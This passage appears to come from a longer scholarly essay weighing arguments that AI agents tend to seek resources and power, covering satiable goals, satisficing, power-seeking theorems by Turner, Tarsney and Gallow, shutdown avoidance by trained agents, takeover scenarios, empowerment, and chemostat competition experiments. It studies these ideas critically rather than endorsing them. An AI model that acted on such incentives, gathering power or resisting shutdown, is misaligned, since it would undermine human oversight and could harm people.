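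A deadline can also limit resource-gathering. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, for which hacking into more computers might help in principle but take too long. If the extra computers would double the system's speed but take six minutes to get, the system could do only eight minutes' worth of ordinary work in the remaining four minutes, less than the ten it could do without them. With an hour, it could do 108 minutes' worth in the remaining 54, instead of 60. But a deadline on one task doesn't remove the reasons to gather resources if the system's goal extends past it. A system whose goal is for its code to keep working for years still has reasons to gather resources after it hands the code in.

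An agent may also care about how it acts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers agents that are averse to seeking power itself. If the aversion is strong enough, an agent will turn down power even when power would lead to outcomes it prefers. He adds that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. The possibility of scruples therefore makes predictions less certain, but it doesn't make restraint more likely than power-seeking. Predicting restraint requires some evidence that the agent has the right scruples, and we usually have such evidence about people.

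The effect of such a goal depends on whether it concerns the agent's own conduct or the state of the world. An agent that refuses to steal has fewer ways of getting rich, but one that wants as little theft as possible in the world might want a large police force, and might steal to pay for it. Carlsmith notes that an AI system could learn to interpret "harmlessness" as minimising harm even in the distant future, which would give it a very long-term goal that its designers never intended.

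The same distinction applies to goals that include leaving things alone. Suppose an agent wants to avoid disturbing a forest. It will cut down trees only if the timber is worth more to it than the harm to the forest. If it wants nobody to disturb the forest, it will still avoid cutting down trees, but it may also want fences, guards and money for lawyers. Both goals discourage the agent from damaging the forest, but the second gives it more reason to take resources from elsewhere.

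### When the system might have miscounted

The system with 20 units gained nothing from one more because it was certain that it had enough. Bostrom replies that an agent is never quite certain, which is why the agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking them. Each check brings much less benefit than the last, but Bostrom says the agent will continue as long as no other action has higher expected utility. His condition is that acquiring the resources has "no relevant cost" to the agent.

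Much depends on that condition. Suppose the system values finishing the task at 100 and failing at 0, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has made an error that would cause it to fail. One extra unit lets it run one check, and each check removes 99% of the remaining chance of error.

| Check | Chance of error before | Chance of error after | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99 |
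| Second | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.0099 |
| Third | 0.0001% | 0.000001% | 0.000099 |

If a unit costs 0.5, the system should get one extra unit and stop, because the second check would cost about 50 times what it gains. If a unit costs 0.001, it should get two. In general, the cost has to fall by a factor of 100 to justify one more check. The system should keep acquiring units forever only if they are free.

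But it isn't obvious what would count as a cost to an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. It doesn't mind working all night, and it has no other projects that need the energy. People stop checking whether they have locked the door because they want to get to work. For a single-minded agent, gathering has a cost only if it makes the paperclips less likely, for instance if taking someone's property provokes them into coming after the agent's stock. A 0.1% chance of losing everything this way costs about 0.1 in the example, which is enough to stop the system after one check. Without such a risk or a second goal, the system with 20 units could go on gathering indefinitely.

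Protection can justify more gathering than checking does, because its benefits may shrink more slowly. Suppose that the system is sure of its count but has a 1% chance of losing its stock to a thief, and that $k$ units of defences reduce this chance to $1\%/(k+1)$. The $k$-th unit then gains it

$$\frac{1}{k(k+1)}.$$

If each unit costs 0.001, the system should acquire 31 units for defence and two for checking. If each costs 0.000001, it should acquire 999 for defence but only three for checking. A satiable goal can therefore lead to a large stockpile if the cost per unit is low and threats are hard to eliminate.

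Tarsney similarly distinguishes between agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please. An easily pleased agent finds most outcomes close to the best possible, so it wants power mainly to protect against a few terrible ones. An agent that is hard to please finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants power to bring about the few it values. The system with its 20 units is easy to please. If it gathers more, it does so to protect against terrible outcomes, and it would have less reason to do so in a safer world.

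### Accepting what is good enough

All of this assumes an agent that looks for the best available plan. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people and animals rarely do this, because they lack the information and computing ability. He proposed that they "satisfice", which means they set a standard for what is good enough and accept an option that meets it. He imagined an organism whose only need is food. It wanders until it sees some, eats, and rests until it has to look again. It has to find food often enough to stay alive, but it doesn't need the best route between meals.

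Satisficing differs from having a satiable goal. A satiable goal limits what an agent values, while satisficing is a way of choosing. Suppose the system with 20 units has three plans, and nothing it cares about makes any of them costly:

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Keep the 20 units | 99% |
| Get one more and check the count | 99.99% |
| Seize every unit in the region and guard them all | 99.9999% |

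A maximiser seizes everything, even though its goal is satiable. A satisficer that requires a 95% chance of success can accept any of the plans, including keeping its 20 units and doing nothing more. But if the first plan it considers is to seize the region, it may accept that plan and stop looking. If it requires a 99.999% chance, only seizing the region meets the requirement.

What a satisficer does therefore depends on its standard and on the order in which it considers plans. An animal with a small brain probably considers short, simple plans first, which would favour restraint. A machine that can generate elaborate plans as easily as simple ones need not start with the simple ones. Simon also thought that standards tend to rise when good options are easy to find, as when a firm meets its profit target and sets a higher one. And a satisficer could accept a plan to build a maximiser to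 pursue its goal, since that plan might well meet its standard.

Designers could make the system choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. It would then keep its 20 units, at least if it counted resources used by anyone acting for it. But the restraint would then come from the preference for using little, which the designers would have to get right.

### When gathering costs almost nothing

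Omohundro and Bostrom could accept most of these points. Under Omohundro's conditional, an agent should get more resources only if they would help, and Bostrom already grants that acquisition may not be worthwhile for an agent with poor technology or equally powerful rivals. Both could also accept that an ordinary agent with several goals will often settle for a moderate amount. Their most worrying predictions are about an agent that can acquire nearly everything while giving up almost nothing.

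Carlsmith argues that an agent that could take over the world easily and in many ways would have little reason to worry about failure, and could look for a route that its scruples didn't forbid. In the inequality, $p$ would be close to 1 and $I$ would be small, so the agent would go ahead if $A$ were even slightly greater than $S$. Resources would then only need to be slightly useful. Tarsney similarly expects near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility. The exceptions are agents that have very good prospects without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

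Thorstad's example of world domination suggests an answer. Most people would dislike ruling the world as well as what they would have to do to get there, and they would still dislike ruling it if getting there were easier. In Carlsmith's terms, $A$ itself would be low. But this answer applies only to agents that share the dislike, and an agent that cared only about digits of pi would have no reason to share it.

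Whether any agent will be in such a position is a separate question. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent system could take over by itself if AI abilities improved extremely quickly. His doubt is that slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help restrain it. Tarsney says that if AI agents instead live in a world like the present one, the usefulness of power may be little help in predicting what they will do. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for absolute power, and seeking more power is risky and usually rules out a quiet private life.

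The two sides also disagree about how common open-ended goals are. Sharadin can point to gum and Bostrom to the digits of pi, but examples can't show what proportion of possible goals favour gathering more resources.

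## How many possible goals favour more resources?

Even a world with three possible outcomes allows infinitely many utility functions, so counting goals can't answer this question. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. Testing the claim that most goals favour more resources therefore requires a definition of "most".

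The usual approach is to imagine drawing a utility function at random and ask which action it will probably favour. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must produce an equally probable utility function. A distribution with this property is called symmetric, and it represents complete ignorance about what the agent wants.

### A fork in the road

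Suppose a robot comes to a fork in the road. The left road ends at a lake. The right road leads to a second fork, where the robot can choose a town or a mountain. The robot cares only about where it ends up, and its utility function is drawn at random in a way that treats the three places alike. Ignoring ties, each place is equally likely to be its favourite. It turns left only if the lake is its favourite, so it turns right two times in three.

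If the right road led to $n$ places, the robot would turn right with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 10/11 for ten places and 100/101 for a hundred. It turns right because the place it wants to go is probably in that direction, not because it values choice for its own sake. For the same reason, a random goal should tend to favour having more money if money puts more outcomes within an agent's reach.

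But the answer depends on what counts as one outcome. The lake has a north and a south shore, and the robot might prefer one of them. If it can choose between them, each road leads to two places and the robot turns right only half the time, even though the roads haven't changed.

| Left road | Right road | Chance of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| The lake | Town or mountain | 2/3 |
| Either shore, as the robot chooses | Town or mountain | 1/2 |
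| Either shore, at random | Town or mountain | 17/24 |
| Either shore, as the robot chooses | Either end of the town or either side of the mountain | 2/3 |

In the third row, a ferry lands on one shore or the other by chance, so the robot compares the average utility of the two shores, $m$, with the higher of the town's and the mountain's utilities. This result also assumes that the utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that the town and the mountain both have utilities below $m$ is then $m^2$. The chance that the robot turns left is the mean of $m^2$, which is $1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24$.

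The last row shows that splitting every place in two restores the original answer. The answer depends on whether one road's outcomes are divided more finely than the other's, and we can't determine that from the map. Which shore a robot reaches doesn't matter if it only wants water, but it does if the robot has arranged to meet somebody on the north shore.

The argument is safer when one option includes everything the other offers. Someone with a car can drive or walk, so they can reach at least as many places as someone without one, however finely we divide the map into places.

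### Rearranging a goal

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of reasoning to agents that act over many steps. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had assumed that resources were useful to their agent, whereas Turner and colleagues wanted to use the structure of the environment to derive what is useful to most agents.

The model is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a reward. The agent maximises its total reward over time, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. An agent with $\gamma$ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step, while one with $\gamma$ near 1 hardly discounts the future.

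They define the power an agent has in state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get from $s$ if its reward function is $R$, and the expectation averages over random reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

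Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, and its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it can move to any of $n$ states in one step and stay there, its power is $n/(n+1)$. Going from one state to two adds about 0.17, but going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.01. The gain shrinks partly because no state can be worth more than 1. On these assumptions, nearly every agent would like more options, but an agent that already has many would give up very little to get another.

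Turner and colleagues point out a weakness in this definition. Power depends on the distribution of reward functions, and if every reward function in that distribution gives the highest reward to being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. So they also use a method that doesn't depend on choosing one distribution. They take any reward function, list every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many of the rearrangements favour each action.

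There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the robot's lake, town and mountain. The lake gets the 10 in two of them, and the robot turns right in the other four. The count is the same for any three different numbers. "Most goals" now means most of the finitely many rearrangements of each goal.

The theorems about these rearrangements rely on symmetry in the environment. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two rooms with two spots each. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either spot or move between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent can stay in only one of the spots. The right-hand room therefore contains a copy of the left-hand one, plus one more option. If a reward function makes the left-hand room better, swapping the rewards of matching spots produces one that makes the right-hand room better. Different reward functions remain different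 after the swap, so at least as many rearrangements favour going right as going left.

This result holds at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the symmetry it requires. For example, a city offers more options than a desert, but it doesn't contain an exact copy of the desert.

### When the future is barely discounted

The conditions become easier to meet as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The best policy then depends only on the agent's average reward in the long run, not on the rewards it collects along the way, so we only have to compare the states, or cycles of states, in which the agent could settle. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in several other states instead, most rearrangements of its rewards make it better to avoid shutdown.

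Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example, ignoring its usual score. If the player moves left, a ghost kills him and the game stays on one final screen. Other moves let him reach thousands of different cycles of game states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with eating pellets.

At the other extreme, when $\gamma$ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state. If each action leads to a single state and the rewards are independent with the same distribution, the two actions are equally likely to be best, whatever states come later. A random goal therefore doesn't make an agent keep its options open unless the agent also looks ahead, which fits the thermostat example.

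The results have limits. An agent that tends not to settle in a state may still pass through it. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. This is possible because power is an average over reward functions, so a few that offer much more reward from one state can raise that state's power even if most offer slightly more elsewhere.

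The theorems are also about options, which aren't the same as resources. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses a room with a vase in it, and optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately because breaking it would leave fewer options. Here, the robot keeps its options open by leaving something alone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. That seems likely in a world where most projects need matter and energy.

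### Agents that learn

Real systems rarely find the best policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace the assumption that they do with a weaker one, called retargetability. A decision procedure has settings, such as the reward function that engineers use to train an agent. Suppose every setting that leads to outcome A can be rearranged in $n$ ways that lead to outcome B, and the resulting settings are all different. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as to A. For the robot at the fork, A is the lake, B is the town or the mountain, and $n$ is 2.

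A procedure has to be fairly capable to be retargetable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to learn to leave the room, so changing the rewards elsewhere can't affect what it does. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far more of the game, and different rewards can lead it to different places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable and so have stronger tendencies to seek power. If so, the fact that a simple learner doesn't gather resources is little evidence about whether a better one would.

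The result also applies to a procedure that ignores the reward function and picks a final screen at random. It nearly always leaves the first room, because nearly all the possible screens are outside it. But the procedure isn't pursuing anything, so a tendency in this sense doesn't show that a system has goals.

For random goals to tend to favour survival, they must also be about what happens later. The player has five possible first moves, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine a case in which every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. Four in five goals favour a fatal move if they rank the moves themselves, but most favour climbing down if they rank what the screen will show a thousand steps later.

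Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask which goals an agent might have learned from its training. They use the example of CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of each level. The training was consistent with two goals, getting the coin and getting to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

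Krakovna and Kramar consider every goal that fits an agent's training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards for states the agent has never visited, so rearranging those rewards gives another goal that fits. Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or go on to any of $n$ states that it could revisit repeatedly. If its goal leads it to shut down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the $n$ states makes it prefer to keep running, because it can then collect the larger reward repeatedly instead of once. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit its training therefore lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90% if there are nine such states.

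The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future very little, that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training, and that rewards are never negative. If every step had a negative reward, the agent might do better by stopping. The most doubtful assumption seems to be that training picks a goal at random from those that fit. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but not at random. It learned to go where the coin had always been.

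### More options in every direction

These theorems mostly concern agents that collect rewards as they move between states. Tarsney wanted a more general result. He considered an agent that faces a finite series of choices and chance events, ends in one of at least three outcomes, and maximises expected utility. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

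His random agents have utility functions drawn from a symmetric distribution. The distribution must not rule out any region of possible utility functions, and there must be no chance that an agent values every outcome equally, because such an agent would have no goal. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

In the simplest case, one situation offers more power than another because it offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more. Tarsney's first proposition is that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the situation with more lotteries. The agent can't do worse there, since it can ignore the additions. For any added lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so there is a positive probability that the agent has one of them.

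For example, suppose an agent's current situation offers only a lottery that gives three outcomes equal chances. A new situation offers the same lottery but also lets the agent choose the first outcome for certain. If its utilities for the outcomes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is a 50% chance that it prefers the first outcome to the lottery and so chooses the new situation. Otherwise the extra option is useless to it, and it picks between the two situations at random. Overall, it chooses the new situation 75% of the time.

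Interiority is more demanding because the wider set must extend beyond the narrower one in every direction. Suppose the new situation lets the agent move five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If it values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, moving five points from the worst to the best raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.55. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes can gain in the same way. Tarsney's second proposition is that a random agent chooses the wider set with probability 1. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome to get the wider set.

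Both propositions are easy to prove, and Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. He notes that birthday candles are also useful if they are free, but that this doesn't mean superintelligent agents will collect them. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative if more specific goals fit them. Survival fits with a little idealisation, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information also fits, because an agent can always act as if it hadn't received the information.

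Resources fit less well. Tarsney says that money, energy and computing power could satisfy interiority if they made an agent better at achieving any end whatever, but he admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". One reason is that, under his definitions, nothing can satisfy interiority if the agent can already bring about some outcome with certainty. An agent that wants exactly that outcome has nothing to gain. Sharadin's gum buyer is in this position if a dollar is certain to be enough. More money may still satisfy inclusion, but only if having it doesn't close off any options, such as living unnoticed.

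Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney's third proposition covers some of these cases. It requires only that the larger set contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, much as in the two-room example. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, because symmetry makes the copy just as attractive as the original, and adding possibilities can't make the set worse.

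But the larger set may not be more likely to be chosen. Suppose one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other path lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second path contains a copy of the first with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus an extra lottery. Yet an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first path, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second, so the two paths are equally likely to be chosen. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have taken the second path anyway. Tarsney shows that the larger set becomes more likely to be chosen if it extends beyond the copy in every direction.

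### Choices that power can't rank

Tarsney proves that no score ranking every situation by how much power it offers can predict what a random agent would choose, unless one knows more about how the agent gets its goals. His proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

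| Agent | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please takes the first path, while the one that is hard to please takes the second. A symmetric draw could produce mostly agents close to the first type or mostly agents close to the second, so knowing that the draw doesn't favour any outcome isn't enough to predict which path a random agent will take.

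The same problem affects resources. Some, such as a strong wall, mainly help an agent avoid disasters, while others, such as a laboratory, mainly help it achieve something unusual. Even if nearly every random agent wants more resources of some kind, we can't predict whether it will build walls or laboratories without knowing what its goals are like.

An agent's choices get easier to predict as it approaches absolute power. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no other situation offers it a new one. Expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power.

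An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by asking. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. It is harder for everyone to get what they want with matter and energy, because two agents can't both burn the same fuel. The theorems about options don't include this kind of rivalry, though it is an important part of the worry about resource-seeking.

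### Gallow's biases

Gallow uses the same basic method but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent gets its desires at random, and asks whether it has more than a $1/n$ chance of choosing a particular action from $n$ options. This is a weak test, since an action can pass it and still be unlikely.

He finds that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires, and choosing actions that give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards resources, survival, new technology or improving its own thinking.

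The lake with two shores illustrates the first bias. A robot that can go to the town, the mountain, or a random shore of the lake chooses the lake with probability 7/24, or about 29%, which is less than one in three. The average of two random utilities is less likely to be very high than a single random utility, so a gamble is less likely to be the best option.

Gallow says the bias towards later choices favours gaining resources only in some decisions. Stopping to gather resources would only delay an agent that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people could remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

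The share of random goals that favour more options depends on how much utility the robot loses by pursuing those options. Suppose that utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that taking the right-hand road lowers the robot's utility by 0.2. Going right is then worthwhile only if the better of the town and the mountain beats the lake by more than 0.2, which happens 47% of the time, compared with 67% without the penalty. If the right-hand road leads to ten places instead of two, the figure with the penalty is 71%. A penalty can therefore remove the majority in favour of more options, and adding further options can restore it.

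Gallow rejects the suggestion that costs will be low for a superintelligent agent. He argues that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. This is right for costs such as guilt or boredom, but less convincing for time, fuel and the risk of failure, which a more capable agent can often reduce regardless of its desires.

The best reply to Gallow uses Tarsney's second proposition. If resources improve an agent's chances in every direction, almost any random goal will favour them. A reader similarly objected in an online discussion that most random agents would gain control early and use it later. Gallow answered that he was not at all confident what randomly chosen desires would favour in that decision.

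The two results are compatible. Gallow asks what follows from rationality and random desires, and his answer depends partly on which decisions the agent faces. Tarsney's result about resources adds an assumption about what resources can do. That assumption seems fair to me for electricity but poor for a warehouse of left shoes, so the case for resource-seeking depends partly on facts about physics and technology.

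### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Turner and colleagues but doubts that it supports the conclusions people draw from it. He objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while the worrying claim is that agents will pursue enough resources to disempower humanity. In the theorems, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, including saving the whales or drinking green tea.

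One can reply that theorems about options apply to resources when resources make those options available. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales could use a ship. This is a good reply to the question of whether the agent has any reason to get more resources, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's question about how many resources the agent would take, or whether it would harm people to get them.

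In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside it, so the theorems imply that most rearrangements of an agent's rewards favour entering it. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad thinks this sounds absurd because a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much alike and value them about equally. If so, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states.

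This is the problem of the two shores on a much larger scale. The best reply is to count only the differences that goals are likely to be about. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in part of their work on Montezuma's Revenge, where the random rewards depend on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds, so screens that show the same items count as one. Few goals would distinguish between the sheep in Dreamland, but many would distinguish between a world with cities and one without. I think the argument works if we count this way, but we can then no longer claim to know nothing about the agent's goals.

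Thorstad also argues that rearranged goals have no influence on the actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

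Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial answer because it rearranges only the rewards that training left open. Thorstad would almost certainly have learned growing up that robbery is wrong, but an AI system might meet situations unlike anything in its training. However, the proof works only if training picks at random among the remaining goals, and Thorstad argues that learning doesn't work that way. For example, a person who has learned not to rob old ladies will probably not rob an old man on the moon, though nobody taught them about that case.

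### Do real goals resemble random ones?

Turner and colleagues, Tarsney, and Gallow do not show that the goals of actual AI systems resemble a random sample of possible goals. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of actual AI agents will be anything close to random. Gallow considers it a fair objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to have that task as its goal than any of the countless other possible goals.

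Real goals also tend to ignore most differences between outcomes. Suppose the robot at the fork finds each place either acceptable or not, with equal chances, and has no further preferences. The right-hand road is strictly better for it with probability 3/8 and the left-hand road with probability 1/8. The rest of the time, it doesn't matter which way the robot goes. With $n$ places on the right, the chance that the right-hand road is strictly better is

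$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right),$$

which never reaches one half. However many places the right-hand road leads to, more than half of these robots would refuse to pay even the smallest toll to take it. The figure of $n/(n+1)$ ignores ties, and satiable goals produce a lot of them.

But real goals could also favour resources more strongly than random ones do, even if they are much less strange. People and companies build machines to make money, run factories and do research, and all of these can use more resources almost indefinitely.

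Random goals are a reasonable way to measure how many options a situation leaves open, even for an agent that doesn't have those goals. In his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner penalised agents for changing their ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals while they worked on their main task. The agents behaved cautiously even when he generated the auxiliary goals at random. An action such as smashing expensive equipment, which ruins an agent's chances of achieving many random goals, is likely to ruin something its designers care about too. Turner also predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, but this prediction doesn't cover how often people would build a system with such an objective.

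Biologists and roboticists have a related measure that doesn't mention goals at all. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as a measure of how much control an agent has over its environment and how well it can sense that control. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the original definition as

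$$\mathfrak{E}^n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A_{1:n};\,O_n),$$

where $A_{1:n}$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $O_n$ is what the agent observes afterwards, and $I$ measures how much information the actions carry about the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among possible sequences.

In an environment without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about. The road to the lake leads to one, so the robot's empowerment there is 0 bits. The road to the town and the mountain leads to two, which gives 1 bit. The two shores count separately only if the robot can choose between them and tell them apart. Dreamland would count as one option for an agent that couldn't distinguish its states. This determines how finely to divide the outcomes, but an agent may care about things it can't sense, such as what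 happens after its death. Turner and colleagues prefer their own measure because they think it gives more intuitive answers in some situations.

According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), the idea behind empowerment is that organisms act to maintain or increase it. The paper suggests that many animal drives help survival and have in common being in control of the environment. It also cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. These results fit the idea but don't show that other animals, or even people in general, act to increase their empowerment.

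An animal might benefit from keeping its options open even though its goals are far from random, because it often doesn't know what it will need next. A squirrel may need food tomorrow, or shelter, or a way to escape from a hawk. A resource that helps with all three is useful to it, just as the right-hand road is useful to an agent with an unknown destination. But squirrels store nuts, which provide food and do little to protect them from hawks. Selection has acted on the needs that squirrels actually had, which were a very uneven sample of the possible ones.

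## Does competition favour the organisms that take most?

On the second view, living things seek resources because those that gathered more left more descendants. Ecologists can test this by putting competitors in the same vessel or soil and seeing which survive. The fastest eaters often die out, and in the simplest experiments the survivors are those that can live on the least food.

### Living on the least

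In the 1970s and 1980s, the American ecologist David Tilman worked out what should happen when several species depend on one scarce resource. A species grows faster when the level of the resource, $R$, is higher, roughly as

$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{rR}{K+R}.$$

Here $r$ is the species' maximum growth rate, and $K$ is the resource level at which it grows at half that rate. A species with a low $K$ still grows well when the resource is scarce. In an example from the teaching site Biology as Poetry, $K$ is 1, and the organism grows at 91% of its maximum rate when the resource level is 10 but at only about 1% when it is 0.01.

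A population holds steady when its growth rate equals its death rate, $m$. Solving for the resource level at which this happens gives

$$R^* = \frac{mK}{r-m}.$$

Below this level the population shrinks. Tilman's rule is that the species with the lowest $R^*$ displaces the others.

Suppose two species both have a death rate of 0.2. The fast one has $r = 1.0$ and $K = 1.0$, so its $R^*$ is $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The slow one has $r = 0.6$ and $K = 0.2$, so its $R^*$ is $0.04/0.4 = 0.10$. While food is plentiful, the fast species pulls ahead. At a food level of 9, it grows at a rate of 0.90 and the slow species at 0.59. But as both populations grow, they eat the food down. At a level of 1, they grow equally fast. At 0.25, the fast species only just replaces its dead, while the slow one is still growing and lowers the food level further, to 0.10. There the fast species grows at 0.09 and dies at 0.2,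 so it disappears.

The result depends on the death rate. If both species die at a rate of 0.5, perhaps because something is eating them, each needs a food level of 1 and neither has an advantage. At a death rate of 0.55, the fast species needs 1.22 and the slow one needs 2.2, so the fast species wins. Speed helps more when members die sooner, because the population has to replace them faster.

A species can win under this rule because its members can live where food is scarce, and still take more of the food in total than its competitor would, so the rule does not mean that the species that eats least wins. Suppose food flows into a vessel at a concentration of 1, the vessel's contents wash out at a rate of 0.2, and washing out is the only cause of death. The slow species leaves 0.10 uneaten, so it consumes 90% of the food that flows in. The fast species would have consumed only 75%. If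 both need the same amount of food to produce one offspring, each individual eats at the same rate, and the slow species has a population 20% larger than the fast species would have had.

### Bacteria short of tryptophan

Stephen Hansen and Stephen Hubbell tested the rule in 1980 with bacteria that couldn't make tryptophan, an amino acid they need to grow. They used a chemostat, a vessel where fresh broth flows in at a constant rate and used broth flows out at the same rate, carrying cells with it. The formula for a chemostat is the same as Tilman's, with the rate of outflow in place of the death rate (MIT OpenCourseWare). Hansen and Hubbell measured how each strain grew alone, predicted which would win, and then put two strains together.

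| Pairing | Strain | Maximum growth per hour | *K* (µg per litre) | Predicted $R^*$ (µg per litre) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *E. coli* | 0.81 | 3.0 | 0.24 | Won |
| 1 | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.91 | 310 | 21.9 | Lost |
| 2 | *E. coli*, drug-resistant | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.20 | Lost |
| 2 | *E. coli*, drug-sensitive | 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.14 | Won |
| 3 | *E. coli*, drug-resistant, with the drug | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.20 | Both survived |
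| 3 | *E. coli*, drug-sensitive, with the drug | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.20 | Both survived |

In the first and most informative pairing, *Pseudomonas* could grow faster than *E. coli*, but it needed about 90 times as much tryptophan to maintain its numbers, and it lost. In the second pairing, the two strains had the same $K$, so the faster one also had the lower requirement, and it won. Both winners started with far fewer cells. For the third pairing, Hansen and Hubbell added enough of the antibiotic nalidixic acid to make the two requirements nearly equal, and both strains were still there when the experiment ended after 120 hours.

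The third result is weaker than the others. At the experiment's flow rate, the vessel's contents were replaced only nine times in 120 hours, and a strain with a very slight disadvantage could have survived much longer than that. But the experiment as a whole is a strong test, because the predictions came from measurements made before the strains were grown together.

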